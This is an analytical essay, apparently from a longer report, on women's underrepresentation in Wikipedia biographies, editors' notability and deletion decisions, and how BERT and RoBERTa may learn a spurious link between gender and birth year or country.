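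The effect of birth year on women's chances of having a biography seems to depend on the country. In *Herstory*, Nekoei and Sinn (2020) built a database of seven million notable people and traced the rise of what they call self-made women. In the nineteenth century, this rise was stronger in countries that had already had a wave of women writers, and the resulting differences between countries have lasted.

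### Occupation

Men are the majority in every category of person on the Wikipedia Gender Dashboard except beauty queens, models and Playboy Playmates. Women's share varies more across Kronk's finer Wikidata categories.

| Occupation | Women's share on Wikidata, August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Catholic priests | 0.0% |
| Baseball players | 0.6% |
| Mathematicians | 10.1% |
| Physicists | 11.2% |
| Computer scientists | 14.8% |
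| Opera singers | 50.2% |
| Dancers | 50.7% |
| Costume designers | 71.5% |
| Nurses | 81.4% |
| Beauty pageant contestants | 98.4% |

Some of these figures reflect the gender makeup of the occupation itself. The Catholic Church, for example, does not ordain women. There are few good comparisons between people who have biographies and everyone in the same occupation.

Klein and colleagues made the broadest comparison, between the gender balance of occupations on Wikidata and in figures from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. Because Wikidata's occupations are more specific, they first merged them into broader ones, counting a pastry chef as a cook, for example. They found a moderate rank correlation of 0.473 in January 2016, but could match only 57% of the Wikidata occupations. The two largest, sportsperson and politician, had no counterpart in the labour statistics, and ordinary jobs such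 as lodging manager had none on Wikidata. When they kept only people born in the United States, for whom the comparison should have been fairest, the correlation became only marginally significant.

Even a perfect rank correlation would say little about distortion. If Wikipedia halved women's share of every occupation, the ranking would be unchanged.

Wikidata's figures are closer to women's share of university faculty. *Does Gender of Administrator Matter?* reports that, in data up to 2010, women held fewer than 20% of US tenured and tenure-track professorships in physics, computer science and other mathematically intensive fields. Wikidata's shares are roughly similar, at 11.2% for physicists and 14.8% for computer scientists. They may well be lower because Wikidata also includes scientists from other countries and earlier generations, when fewer women worked in these fields. The right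 comparison depends on the year, since women went from under 35% of the world's university professors in 1990 to nearly 44% in 2020, according to *Gender gap in citations, h-index, and representation*.

A better method is to start with a list of people in an occupation and check which of them have articles, because this gives the inclusion rates directly. Alvarez-Ponce and Iyengar did this for biology professors in 2026. According to ThePrint, an Indian news site, men were still significantly more likely to have a biography in 2018, but by 2022 women were. The gender more likely to have a biography within an occupation can therefore change in four years, and two copies of Wikipedia used for training are often further apart than that.

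Sport has the largest effect on the overall figures. *Princ-wiki-a Mathematica* (Eppstein, Lewis and colleagues, 2024), a guide to writing about mathematics on Wikipedia, attributes part of the encyclopedia's male majority to its many professional athletes. In Gray's counts, athletes are 43% of living people with biographies. Women are 16% of those athletes and 32% of everyone else. Excluding athletes therefore narrows the gap but still leaves women well short of half.

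Laouenan and colleagues, by contrast, attribute the long rise in women's share mainly to the growth of sport and culture, which they describe as much more balanced between the sexes than government and academia. Gray's counts fit this explanation better for culture than for sport. In every decade of birth, women's share is lower among athletes than among everyone else combined, so a growing proportion of athletes lowers women's overall share. Sport could still have a larger share of women than politics or the army had in earlier centuries.

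### Missing birth dates and recorded gender

All the figures by birth year leave out people whose birth year is missing, and women are overrepresented among them. Of the 1,066,678 living people in Gray's counts, 150,574 had no birth year, and 35.4% of this group were women. The year was missing for 20% of women and 12% of everyone else. Occupation seems to account for much of this difference, as only 2% of athletes lacked a birth year, compared with 23% of other people.

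Figures by birth year therefore give too much weight to athletes. They also slightly understate women's share, which is 23.2% among people with a known birth year and 24.9% among all living people with biographies. Whether they misstate the trend depends on when the people without a known birth year were born. If most of the women in that group are young professionals, women's share has risen more steeply than the figures suggest. Biographies that give a birth year may still be more relevant to a language model, since it can learn little about the link between gender and birth year from an article that never gives the year.

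Comparisons between countries are less certain than those between birth years, because birthplace is missing far more often than birth date. Laouenan and colleagues had no birthplace for 34% of the people in the English edition and no birth date for 8%. On Wikidata as a whole, Kronk found no birthplace for 64% of people and no citizenship for 62%.

Missing gender data is a serious problem when estimating women's share from Wikidata, but not from Wikipedia. Nearly 20% of the people in Kronk's data had no stated gender. If all of them were men, women's share would be 23% instead of 28.71%, and if all were women, it would be 43%. In Laouenan and colleagues' data, gender was missing for only 0.09% of people in English Wikipedia.

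Wikidata records gender under a single heading, "sex or gender", and by 2016 editors had entered 36 different values for it. It lists trans women and trans men separately from women and men. In Kronk's data, trans and nonbinary people together make up 0.02% of those with a stated gender, too few to change the shares for women and men or to show how selection affects trans and nonbinary people.

Laouenan and colleagues compared the gender listed in Wikidata with the first gendered pronoun in each biography. The two disagreed for about 0.5% of people. Language models are trained on these same pronouns, so Wikidata's gender labels are a close substitute for them in biographies of men and women.

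## How editors decide notability, and whether women face a higher bar

The physicist Donna Strickland had no article on the English Wikipedia when she won a share of the Nobel Prize in Physics in October 2018. She was the first woman to win it in 55 years and the third ever. Gérard Mourou, who won it with her for the same work on lasers, had been the subject of an article since 2005.

Editors had already removed one article about Strickland and declined another. An editor flagged the first for "speedy deletion" within six minutes of its creation on 7 March 2014. *Ms. Categorized* (Tripodi, 2021) presents the removal as a judgement on Strickland's achievements, but The Signpost attributes it to a copyright violation. In March 2018 a new editor wrote the second for Articles for Creation, where volunteers review drafts before publication. A reviewer declined it on 23 May because the "submission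 is about a person not yet shown to meet notability guidelines". According to Fortune (2018), the draft cited four major scientific awards and Strickland's term as president of the Optical Society, a professional body.

Authors can revise and resubmit a declined draft. Here the reviewer found the sources insufficient, and the author could have added better ones. But the author never edited Wikipedia again, as the reviewer later recounted in The Signpost, and no other editor had worked on the draft by the time of the review. Maher (2018), then head of the foundation that runs Wikipedia, conceded that the encyclopedia had a problem but argued that it reflected a much larger one outside it. We can't tell from this case how much of the problem lies with editors, because a man with the same draft might also have been turned down.

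*Survival of the Notable* (Huq and Ciampaglia, 2024) describes four processes for deleting published Wikipedia articles. Speedy deletion is for clear cases such as vandalism, and proposed deletion is for articles that nobody is likely to defend. A third process covers biographies of living people that cite no references. Disputes over notability go to Articles for Deletion, where any editor can nominate an article and anyone can join the discussion. After about a week, an administrator reads the arguments and carries out the decision. The article may be kept, deleted, merged into another article or turned into a redirect to another page. If the editors reach no consensus, the article stays.

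### Comparing the women and men who got in

If editors demand more of women, the women with biographies should on average be more notable than the men. Men should also outnumber women most among borderline cases, where editors have the most discretion. *Women Through the Glass Ceiling* (Wagner, Graells-Garrido and colleagues, 2016) tested both predictions on 590,741 English biographies with a usable birth date. Women were 7.8% of the 134,306 people born before 1900 and 16.8% of the 456,435 born later.

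The researchers mainly measured notability by the number of Wikipedia language editions with an article about the person. Among people born since 1900 who appeared in only one edition, there were 5.62 men for every woman, compared with the 4.94 expected if gender labels were randomly reshuffled. This group included 45% of the men and 40% of the women. After accounting for profession and decade of birth, women born since 1900 appeared in about 12% more editions than men.

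The result was different for people born before 1900. Men were again overrepresented among people with an article in only one language edition (13.28 men per woman, against an expected 11.73), but after the same adjustments women appeared in about 4% fewer editions than men. Wagner and colleagues therefore did not claim a glass ceiling for this group, which leaves the evidence weakest for the period with the smallest share of women.

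They also checked how widely people searched Google for about 5,000 of the biographies' subjects, all born in the twentieth century. Searches for the women passed Google's reporting threshold in an average of 1.93 regions, compared with 1.51 for the men. The median was zero for both, and the number of months with enough searches did not differ significantly. They did not adjust this comparison for profession or birth year, although the women tended to be younger and younger people may attract more searches.

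Wagner and colleagues wrote that their analysis of the glass ceiling "does not permit an assessment of its origin". Editors might apply a stricter standard to women, or newspapers and historians might have done so before them. Men might also be more likely to write articles about themselves.

Average notability depends on how far people exceed the standard as well as on the standard itself, so even a difference in averages does not prove that anybody applied a stricter standard to one group. Suppose everyone needs 10 newspaper articles to get a biography. Among the men who qualify, 100 have 10 articles and 50 have 40. Among the women who qualify, 10 have 10 articles and 10 have 40. The women average 25 articles and the men 20, although both groups faced the same standard.

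Krivaa and Coscia (2024), in *Traces of Unequal Entry Requirement for Illustrious People on Wikipedia*, looked for evidence of a higher bar for women in the links between biographies. They took people born between 1750 and 1950 who had pages in several languages, and built a network of 8,177 men and 1,363 women. Each link's weight was the number of times one person's biography named the other. They then removed links whose weight could plausibly be due to chance, using increasingly strict thresholds. At the strictest threshold, 52% of the women still had at least one link, compared with 40% of the men. They interpreted this to mean that women needed stronger ties to other notable people to be included. Coscia calls this a "glass door" in *The Glass Door of Wikipedia's Notable People*.

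To test this, they compared pages created in March, when editors make a special effort to write about women, with pages created in other months. The gap between women and men was 5.5 percentage points for the March pages and 12.3 points for the rest. This fits their explanation, but the March sample is small. If March had an average share of the women's pages, it contained only about 110 of them, few enough for chance to move the gap by several points. The gap had also closed among pages created since 2020, though the researchers warn that editors may have run out of men from the period to add.

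The stronger links could also arise because many women from these centuries have biographies on account of a famous husband or father, whose name would come up repeatedly. Wagner and colleagues found that "her husband" was among the three phrases most strongly associated with women born before 1900. A woman known partly through her family could have a strong link to another biography without having faced a stricter test. March campaigns might also add women with different kinds of careers.

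*It's a Man's Wikipedia?* (2015), an earlier study by Wagner and three other researchers, compared six language editions with three outside lists of notable people and found that the editions covered the listed women and men equally well. This is evidence against a higher bar, but Wagner and colleagues later pointed out that the lists might be biased too. If a woman has to be more notable than a man to get onto a list, Wikipedia could cover the listed women and men equally well and still hold women to a higher bar.

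### Nominations for deletion

Deletion debates record editors' decisions, so they give more direct evidence of what editors do. Tripodi attended 15 edit-a-thons, events at which volunteers write articles together, and interviewed 33 participants. She then collected 22,174 biographies that editors had nominated for deletion between January 2017 and February 2020. Women's share of all biographies rose from 16.83% to 18.25% in this period, but their share of nominations was consistently above 25% and reached 41% in April 2017.

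Editors decided to keep about 25% of the women's biographies nominated for deletion and 17% of the men's. Tripodi calls the kept articles "miscategorized" because their subjects turned out to be notable. One of her examples is Lois K. Alexander Lane, who founded two museums of Black fashion. The new article about Lane linked to seven independent sources, including *The Washington Post*, but an editor removed it from the main encyclopedia and gave the reason in the same words the reviewer had used for Strickland's draft.

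Both comparisons have weaknesses. Editors are more likely to challenge biographies of living people, and these include a higher proportion of women than biographies in general. Comparing women's share of deletion nominations with their share of all biographies therefore exaggerates the effect of gender. The higher rate of keeping women's articles could mean that nominators challenge women who plainly qualify, or that women's articles have better defenders. Tripodi reports that WikiProject Women in Red uses a bot to alert members when somebody nominates one of the project's articles.

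Huq and Ciampaglia dealt with the first problem using survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study how long patients live. They used it to study how long articles last before someone nominates them. The method compares articles that have existed for the same length of time, and it can include those that nobody has nominated yet. The data covered 1,975,779 biographies and 84,366 nominations from 2001 to November 2023.

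Editors had nominated 5.5% of the women's biographies for deletion and 4.0% of the men's, an unadjusted ratio of 1.38. After adjusting for when the article was created and whether its subject was living, recently dead or historical, women's biographies were still 26% more likely to be nominated than men's biographies of the same age. These factors therefore explain some of the raw gap, but most of it remained. In Wikipedia's early years, men's biographies were more likely to be nominated, but women's have been more likely since about 2006.

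The analysis did not adjust for occupation or for the quality of an article's sources. Most athletes with Wikipedia biographies are men. If editors nominate athletes for deletion less often than other people, that alone would lower the nomination rate for men's biographies, even if editors treat women and men in the same occupation alike. The 26% is good evidence that women's biographies are challenged more often, but weaker evidence that gender is the reason.

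The gender gap was also larger for people born before 1907, whom the study classed as historical. Editors nominated historical figures for deletion much less often than living people, but the ratio of women's risk to men's was about 1.5 times as high among historical figures as among the living. Nomination thus depends on gender and birth date together, which can link the two among the biographies that remain.

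Once nominated for deletion, women's biographies fared better than men's, as Tripodi had found. Editors deleted 45.9% of the nominated women's biographies and 52.4% of the men's, and took longer to agree on deleting the women's. When editors merged or redirected a biography, they sent women's to a man's biography about 20% of the time and men's to a woman's less than 2% of the time. Women who lose a separate article this way may remain on Wikipedia only in a man's biography.

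Lemieux, Zhang and Tripodi, in *"Too Soon" to Count?*, examined a common argument for deletion, that it is "too soon" for an article because the person does not yet have enough independent coverage. According to Huq and Ciampaglia's account of the study, women scholars with high media coverage were more likely to lose their articles on these grounds, whatever their race, while men with high coverage were not. The study examines editors' decisions more directly than a count of nominations does, because it considers how much coverage people had. But the researchers estimated coverage from search engines, which do not distinguish independent profiles from pages on an employer's website, a distinction editors should make.

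Deletion debates can explain very little of why so few biographies are about women. In Huq and Ciampaglia's data, these debates removed 9,432 women's biographies and 31,388 men's. Restoring all of them would raise women's share of biographies by 0.07 percentage points, from 19.72% to 19.79%, which is still about 30 points short of half. The data omit many deleted articles, but even if there were four times as many deletions in the same proportions, restoring them would raise women's share by only about a quarter of a point.

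This calculation does not include speedy deletions, declined drafts or articles that editors never write because they fear deletion. A leading member of Women in Red told Tripodi that she avoided rising scientists and mostly wrote about dead women, who she thought would attract less attention. If many editors do the same, counting deleted articles understates the effect of deletion debates.

### Starting with everyone who might qualify

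None of these studies counted the people who never had an article. Coscia notes that a true test of fairness would require finding women in the historical archives who were as accomplished as the men Wikipedia includes, which is not feasible for most of history. Researchers could make this comparison for a present-day profession with a public list of members.

David Alvarez-Ponce and Niveda Iyengar did this for biology professors in *Monitoring the gender gap in the coverage of biology professors on Wikipedia* (2026), the study that found the recent reversal in favour of women. They listed all 2,104 women and 3,721 men who were tenured or tenure-track biology professors at 146 leading US research universities in 2024, and searched for each on the English Wikipedia. They found articles about 197 of the women (9.36%) and 278 of the men (7.47%).

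The difference is larger among senior academics. Among full professors, 19.42% of women and 12.66% of men had an article, as Dolan (2026) reports in *Female biology professors are now more likely to have a Wikipedia page*. Among assistant professors, the rates were nearly equal. Women were 47% of the assistant professors but only 30% of the full professors, according to WIA Report's *Women Biology Faculty Are More Likely Than Their Male Peers...* (2026). Since few junior academics have articles, this lowers the overall figure for women.

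The researchers also sorted the professors into 13 groups by h-index, a measure of how many publications a scholar has and how often others cite them. In the nine groups with the highest scores, women were significantly more likely than men to have a Wikipedia article. This is stronger evidence than the study's finding that men with articles had more publications on average than women with articles. Male biologists at these universities publish more in general, so the men with articles could have more publications even if editors held both to the same standard.

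Editors' choices seem to be the main reason for the reversal. *Women in blue?* (Bayer and Czarking0, 2026) quotes the study's finding that members of Women in Red created 78 of the 163 articles about these women created since 2015. Without those 78, 5.7% of the women would have had an article, compared with 7.5% of the men. The true difference is probably smaller, because other editors might have written some of those articles.

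The figures for earlier years are less reliable. The study used the creation dates of articles about people who were professors in 2024, so it missed anyone who had retired or left by then. It also covered only one field at well-known universities. Dolan notes that earlier analyses of sociology, economics and physics found that men were roughly twice as likely as women to have a biography.

A survey of 1,839 professors in Germany suggests that the reversal extends beyond American biologists. Bayer and Czarking0 report that the odds of having an article on the German Wikipedia were about 1.4 times as high for women as for men, but only in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. Their statistical models included press coverage, which is closer to the notability criterion than a publication count is. Professors with more press articles were slightly more likely to have a biography,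 while publications and awards made no clear difference.

### Would equal treatment produce equal numbers?

Treating male and female professors equally would not by itself make half of all biographies about women. Koren, in *Women are somewhat under-represented on the English-language Wikipedia*, a 2025 opinion article in The Signpost, argues that women's fair share of biographies depends on how strict the notability test is. An encyclopedia of all 117 billion people who have ever lived would be about half women, but a list of the 50 most influential people in history would not be, because women had far fewer chances to gain influence.

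Koren tested this on Wikipedia editors' lists of the most important topics. Women were 8.2% of the 110 people on one short list, 10.2% of the 1,955 on a longer one and 16.8% of the 14,645 on the longest. Extending the trend to about two million biographies gave a share of roughly 25%. Women had about 19% of Wikipedia's biographies when he did the analysis, so by this standard they are underrepresented, but by much less than a comparison with 50% suggests.

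The 25% is a rough guess, and Koren himself calls the method "rather pseudo-scientific". Editors compiled the lists, so the editors' biases, if any, would also affect the benchmark. The lists also cover different periods. People born in 1922 or later made up less than 1% of the shortest of the three lists and 39% of the longest, so women's share may rise with length mostly because longer lists include more recent people. This would also explain an apparent conflict with Wagner and colleagues, who found that women born since 1900 were less common among the least notable people than among the most notable.

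A language model could still learn a false link between gender and birth date from an encyclopedia that is fair in Koren's sense, because women would be rarer among the most influential people of early periods.

### Why the route does not matter to the collider argument

The best evidence that gender affects editors' decisions comes from the studies of professors, where those decisions now favour women in some fields. The deletion studies suggest a bias against women, but they do not compare people with the same occupation and sources. Neither effect is large enough to explain why only 20% of Wikipedia's biographies are about women. Most of the gap probably arises earlier, because women had fewer chances to do notable work and their work was less often recorded, although no study has measured these stages for Wikipedia as a whole.

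In McMilin's causal graph, gender can affect inclusion through access to resources, even if every editor applies the notability rule without bias. If a university excluded women in 1820 but admitted them in 1980, that change alone could make women's disadvantage vary with birth date.

Editors' efforts to add women can even strengthen the link between gender and birth date. In the earlier invented example, Wikipedia had biographies of 40 men and 4 women from the early cohort and 60 men and 20 women from the late one, an odds ratio of 3.33. Suppose a campaign adds 20 women from the late cohort, where sources are easier to find. Women's share of all biographies rises from 19% to 31%, but the odds ratio doubles to 6.67. To keep it at 3.33, the campaign would also have to double the number of early women, from 4 to 8. Editors who prefer to write about women long dead would help limit the increase.

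## BERT and RoBERTa: guessing gender from a year or a country

In 2022 McMilin tested whether language models change their prediction of a person's gender when only the year or country in a sentence changes. She used BERT and RoBERTa, a 2019 Facebook model with nearly the same design as BERT but trained longer and on more text. She chose years and countries because, unlike occupation, they should have no link to gender among people in general.

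She described the experiment in two workshop papers. The later paper used more sentences and added smaller versions of both models.

### The masked gender task

The masked gender task works on BERT and RoBERTa without changes because both models were trained to fill in hidden words. Each test sentence hides the word for a person and gives only the person's stage of life and a year or country. Examples are "In 1953, ___ was a teenager" and "In Mali, ___ will be an adult".

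The sentences come from two templates, one with the year or country at the start and one with it at the end. McMilin combined these with six life stages ("a child", "a kid", "an adolescent", "a teenager", "an adult" and "all grown up") and three verb forms ("was", "is" and "will be"), which makes 36 sentences for each year or country. The later paper added "became" and "becomes", bringing the total to 60. McMilin left out old age because many places have unequal numbers of elderly men and women.

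The years run from 1801 to 2011 in the first paper and from 1801 to 2001 in the later one. The 20 countries are the ten lowest and the ten highest in the World Economic Forum's 2021 gender gap ranking, from Afghanistan, Yemen and Iraq at the bottom to Norway, Finland and Iceland at the top. McMilin copied the list unchanged to avoid picking countries that suited her hypothesis.

For each sentence, McMilin took the model's five most probable words and added up the probabilities of the male and female ones separately, using 12 pairs such as he/she, man/woman and husband/wife. If the top five words were "he" (40%), "she" (25%), "I" (10%), "it" (5%) and "there" (3%), the male score would be 40% and the female score 25%. She then averaged these scores over all the sentences for each year or country.

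The cut-off at five words can exaggerate small changes. If the fifth word has a probability of 3%, "she" counts as zero at 2.9% but in full at 3.1%. McMilin used five because it was the software's default, and she did not try other values.

### Results for years and countries

McMilin fitted a straight line to the scores for each model. The slope is the change in the average score, in percentage points, from one year or country on the list to the next. The correlation coefficient, r, measures how closely the points follow the line, and is 1 or −1 if they lie exactly on it. The table gives the first paper's results, including those for copies of BERT that McMilin trained further on Wikipedia biographies.

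| Feature and model | Female slope | Female r | Male slope | Male r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year, BERT large | 0.235 | 0.826 | −0.016 | −0.116 |
| Year, RoBERTa large | 0.149 | 0.759 | −0.055 | −0.290 |
| Year, BERT trained further on biographies | 0.558 | 0.929 | −0.558 | −0.929 |
| Year, same with birth date added | 0.616 | 0.936 | −0.616 | −0.936 |
| Country, BERT large | 0.381 | 0.476 | −0.589 | −0.701 |
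| Country, RoBERTa large | 0.277 | 0.724 | −0.247 | −0.525 |
| Country, BERT trained further on biographies | 0.817 | 0.763 | −0.817 | −0.763 |
| Country, same with birthplace added | 0.591 | 0.752 | −0.591 | −0.752 |

Every model gave female words a higher probability in later years, with correlations above 0.75. The change is modest. McMilin used more than 700 sentences about years, at 36 per year, so the list included at least 20 years. BERT's fitted line for female words therefore rises by at least 4.5 percentage points from the first year to the last, and RoBERTa's by at least 2.8.

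A rise in the probability of female words is not enough to show a link between gender and year, because male words may rise in proportion. If "he" rose from 20% to 40% while "she" rose from 5% to 10%, "she" would still have a fifth of the probability given to the two pronouns. McMilin noted that both models gave more probability to both male and female words after 2000. Over the whole period, though, the male lines fall slightly while the female lines rise, so the balance did shift towards women.

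For countries, the scores for both genders changed. From Afghanistan to Iceland, BERT's fitted line for female words rises by about 7 percentage points and its line for male words falls by about 11. RoBERTa's lines move in the same directions, by about 5 points each.

The later paper compared the large versions of both models with the base versions, which have about a third as many parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). McMilin saw no obvious trend with size and called the effect "scale agnostic", though two sizes of two closely related models are limited evidence for that.

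In the abstract on the first workshop's website, McMilin reports the same link in DistilBERT, a smaller model derived from BERT, and XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual model. McMilin calls it a dose-response relationship, a medical term for an effect that grows with the dose, which here is the change of year. A steady response is unlikely to be chance, but anything else that changed steadily over two centuries could also produce one.

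Before McMilin, Google PAIR's *What Have Language Models Learned?*, an interactive article by Adam Pearce from July 2021, put years in front of sentences about occupations. In BERT's predictions, the gap between "he" and "she" shrank between 1908 and 2018 by about the same amount for every occupation, although real occupations changed at very different rates, and accounting went from mostly male to mostly female. BERT therefore seems to have learned a general shift towards "she" rather than the history of each occupation. McMilin removed the occupation from the sentences and proposed selection as the cause.

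### Models trained further on biographies

To see how strong the link could become, McMilin fine-tuned copies of BERT base, which means she trained them further on a smaller set of text. She started with about 730,000 English Wikipedia biographies and kept the roughly 105,000 that had a birth date, a birthplace and at least one gendered word. Each copy learned to predict whether a hidden word was male or female. She put the person's birth date in front of each biography for one copy, the birthplace for another, and neither for a third.

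McMilin treats these models as a rough upper limit on the link a model could learn. They also provide the most direct evidence that it can be learned from biographies. The models were trained on encyclopedia entries, yet they still showed the link when tested on bare statements about a teenager or a child.

However, the fine-tuned models had only two possible answers, which by itself makes a slope steeper. Suppose "he" stays at 40% while "she" rises from 10% to 15%. With only these two options, the share for "she" rises from 20% to 27%, so a 5-point increase becomes a 7-point one without any further learning. BERT had also learned some link between gender and year before fine-tuning. A fairer comparison would fine-tune another copy, with the same two answers, on biographies in which women's share is the same for every birth year. Without that comparison, we can't tell how much of the steeper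 slope came from the biographies.

McMilin expected models that saw the birth date or birthplace in training to show the strongest link, and so to give an upper limit. The results for years matched this, but for countries the slope was steeper in the model that saw neither. Before any fine-tuning, BERT's male slope for countries (−0.589) was already almost as steep as that of the copy trained with birthplaces (−0.591).

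### The Reddit comparison

McMilin argued that selection could also affect text from Reddit, a website of separate discussion forums. Even if a forum's topic is neutral, its moderators and regular members may make it harder for one gender to take part. A model trained on Reddit text could then link the forum's name to gender.

BERT's training text was Wikipedia and books. RoBERTa's also included OpenWebText, a collection of web pages that Reddit users had linked to, so RoBERTa had probably encountered the selection and BERT probably had not. McMilin compared the two models on sentences such as "___ is a kid. gifs.", where the last word is the name of a forum. She used about 60 large forums, ordered by the percentage of commenters who reported being women.

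RoBERTa had a female slope of 0.071 and a correlation of 0.335, while BERT had a slope of 0.006 and a correlation of 0.049. McMilin wrote that BERT's coefficients were roughly a fifth to a tenth of RoBERTa's and that this appeared to support the hypothesis, but called for more robust tests.

Something in RoBERTa's training made its predictions change with the forums' names when BERT's barely did. The names are gendered topics in themselves, in a list that begins with video games and American football and ends with "sex" and "relationships". That alone doesn't explain RoBERTa's result, because most of these words must also have appeared in the Wikipedia articles and novels BERT was trained on.

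Selection on Reddit may not explain RoBERTa's guesses. *A Domain-adaptive Pre-training Approach for Language Bias Detection in News* (2022) says that RoBERTa's training text also included news and a collection meant to teach commonsense reasoning. Ordinary news and web pages could link football to men and relationships to women regardless of who comments on Reddit. OpenWebText consists of the pages that Reddit users linked to, not their comments, so McMilin had to assume that the forums' names would appear on those pages in the context of Reddit, and that the mix of commenters would affect the words around those names.

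The training method can also change a model's pronoun predictions, even when the training text is the same. *Seq vs Seq* (2025) compared pairs of models trained on the same data, one to fill in hidden words and the other to predict the next word. The models that filled in hidden words were much more likely to choose a gender-neutral pronoun. BERT and RoBERTa both fill in hidden words, but their training differed in other ways, so their training text may not fully explain the difference between their predictions.

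### What a straight line can hide

McMilin calculated the slopes and correlations from each item's position in its list, so the tenth country counts as 10 whatever its score in the ranking. This makes little difference for years if they are evenly spaced, but it hides a large gap in the list of countries. The tenth country on McMilin's list (Saudi Arabia) ranked 147th of the 156 countries in the World Economic Forum's ranking, and the eleventh (Switzerland) ranked 10th.

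The list combines the top ten and bottom ten countries in the ranking. If a model gave all of the bottom ten the same female score and all of the top ten the same higher score, the correlation would be 0.87, even though the model didn't distinguish between countries within either group. The observed correlations for female words, 0.476 and 0.724, may therefore reflect only a difference between the two groups, and they do not show that the predictions follow the ranking from country to country.

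Averaging also makes high correlations easier to obtain. Each point averages 36 sentences, which removes differences between wordings before the correlation is calculated. McMilin calls the assumption of a straight line "improbable" and uses the coefficients only to compare models. When the variable is the year, the shape of the curve would be better evidence of the cause than its average slope, because different kinds of text would produce different curves.

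### Other explanations for the link

One possible cause is the generic "he", which writers once used for a person of either gender, as in "every student must bring his book". Many eighteenth-century grammarians approved of it, according to Oxford University Press's *Gender politics of the generic "he"*. A model trained on many old texts might connect early dates with "he" because of this usage, regardless of who was famous.

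BERT's training text contains little old prose, however. Volunteers have written Wikipedia since 2001, although they copied some early articles from the 1911 *Encyclopædia Britannica*. The books come from BookCorpus, which Bandy and Vincent (2021), in *Addressing "Documentation Debt" in Machine Learning Research*, traced to free books that were on the self-publishing site Smashwords in 2014. Romance makes up 26.1% of the books, fantasy 13.6% and vampire stories 5.4%. The generic "he" also fits McMilin's sentences poorly, since saying that somebody was a teenager in 1953 describes a particular person.

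A second possibility is that books and news articles mention men and women in proportions that change over time, independently of Wikipedia. In American books, male pronouns outnumbered female ones by about 3.5 to 1 between 1900 and 1945, by 4.5 to 1 in the 1950s and early 1960s, and by 2 to 1 in the 2000s. A model that learned from these books would favour "he" most strongly around 1960.

Older novels would produce another curve. *The Transformation of Gender in English-Language Fiction* (Underwood, Bamman and Lee, 2018) analysed 104,000 works of fiction and measured how much of the description of characters concerned women. This share fell from the middle of the nineteenth century to the middle of the twentieth and began to recover around 1970. Over the same hundred years, the share of fiction written by women fell from about half to about a quarter. A model trained on those novels should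 therefore make "she" less probable as the year moves from 1850 to 1950.

Among biographies, by contrast, women's share rose through most of the years after 1800. A steady rise from 1801 would therefore fit biographies better than novels, while a dip around 1960 would fit novels better. McMilin plotted every year tested, but the reported coefficients show only the overall direction.

Books make up a large part of BERT's training text and appear to make that text less male. Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026), in *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, rebuilt the training text as closely as they could from Wikipedia and a newer copy of the book collection. Words for women and girls made up 1.30% of the rebuilt text and words for men and boys 1.83%, so about 42% of the gendered words were female. Women were the subjects of only 17.4% of Wikipedia biographies in 2018, so biographies can't be the only important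 source of BERT's gender associations. Recent novels could create a separate link between gender and date, for example if romances are mostly set in the present and war stories in the past.

News is unlikely to be the main source of the link with years, because BERT had no news in its training text, yet its female slope for years is steeper than RoBERTa's. Both of BERT's slopes for countries are also steeper. We would expect these differences if Wikipedia were the source, because RoBERTa's additional text would dilute Wikipedia's effect. But this compares only two models, and they differed in many ways besides the amount of other text.

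The hardest alternative to rule out is that BERT learned the link from Wikipedia articles other than biographies. An article about a battle or a parliament names the people who took part, and in earlier centuries most of them were men. The notability rule determines which subjects get an article, not who is named in it. If BERT learned the link from these articles, the link would still result from the exclusion of women from armies and parliaments, but not from the rule about biographies. These articles would also produce much the same curve as biographies, so even a careful look at its shape could not distinguish the two explanations.

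For countries, the main rival explanation is that the models learned a stereotype from text about the country as a whole. Afghanistan, Yemen, Iraq and Syria have all had recent wars, and reports of fighting mention many men. Saudi Arabia is not a neutral case either, because it has many male migrant workers, as does Qatar.

The ranking is a poor proxy for Wikipedia's treatment of each country. In Klein and Konieczny's data, South Korea had almost the same share of women among its biographies as Sweden, despite ranking far lower on the Forum's index. If BERT learned the link from biographies, it should give "she" about the same probability in a sentence about South Korea as in one about Sweden. If it learned a general idea of which countries treat women equally, the probability for South Korea should be closer to those for countries at the bottom of the list. The results for McMilin's 20 countries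 cannot distinguish these explanations because none of the countries comes from the middle of the ranking.

### Right about text, wrong about people

The models' guesses could be correct as predictions of text. BERT's developers trained it to fill gaps in Wikipedia and books, where "he" may be the more common word near early dates. Google PAIR agrees that BERT does this job well and says the trouble comes from using it for other purposes. In another example from the article, which doesn't involve gender, BERT's most likely predictions for a birth year include 1800, 1900 and 2000. Births do not cluster at the start of a century, but round numbers are common in text.

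McMilin largely agrees and argues only that the correlations need not hold for people in general, so most of this disagreement is about which target population to choose.

But the defence also assumes that BERT's predictions match its training text, which nobody has shown. To check this, researchers would have to count the pronouns near each year in that text and compare the proportions with BERT's predictions. If "she" made up 20% of the pronouns near 1850 and BERT gave it a probability of 10%, BERT would be wrong about the text as well as about people. McMilin's slopes can't settle this because they show the direction in which the predictions change, not whether the predictions match the pronoun counts.

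Other tests of gender bias have used sentences such as "a woman is walking" as neutral baselines. McMilin warns that these baselines may contain the same kind of spurious link. Adding a place or a date to one of them could then change the measured bias even if the subject of the test stayed the same.

### The missing training experiment

All this evidence comes from comparing finished models or from adding biographies to a model that already showed the link. A direct test would be to train identical models from scratch on texts that differ only in their biographies, then run the masked gender task on each. The table shows four versions of the training text and the results expected under each explanation.

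| Wikipedia biographies in the training text | If biographies cause the link with year | If other text causes it |
|---|---|---|
| Left as they are | "She" rises with year | "She" rises with year |
| Replaced by other articles of the same total length | Link weakens or disappears | Link remains |
| Women's share made equal for every birth year | Link weakens or disappears | Link remains |
| Women's share made to fall with birth year | Link weakens further or reverses | Link remains |

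Making women the same share of biographies for every birth year is the most informative change, because the model would still be trained on biographies, most of them about men. In the invented example, the early cohort has 40 men and 4 women, and the late one has 60 men and 20 women. Removing the biographies of 28 early men would make women 25% of both cohorts. Other text of the same length would have to replace those biographies, so that every model was trained on the same amount.

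Swapping genders throughout the training text would not answer the question. Researchers have already used such swaps to train Zari, a version of BERT. For every sentence that contained a gendered noun, they added a copy with the noun replaced by its counterpart. Google PAIR reports that Zari gives "he" and "she" equal probability for both nurses and doctors. If Zari also showed no link between gender and year, that would fit every explanation based on the words in the training text, because the swapping changed novels and battle articles as well as biographies.

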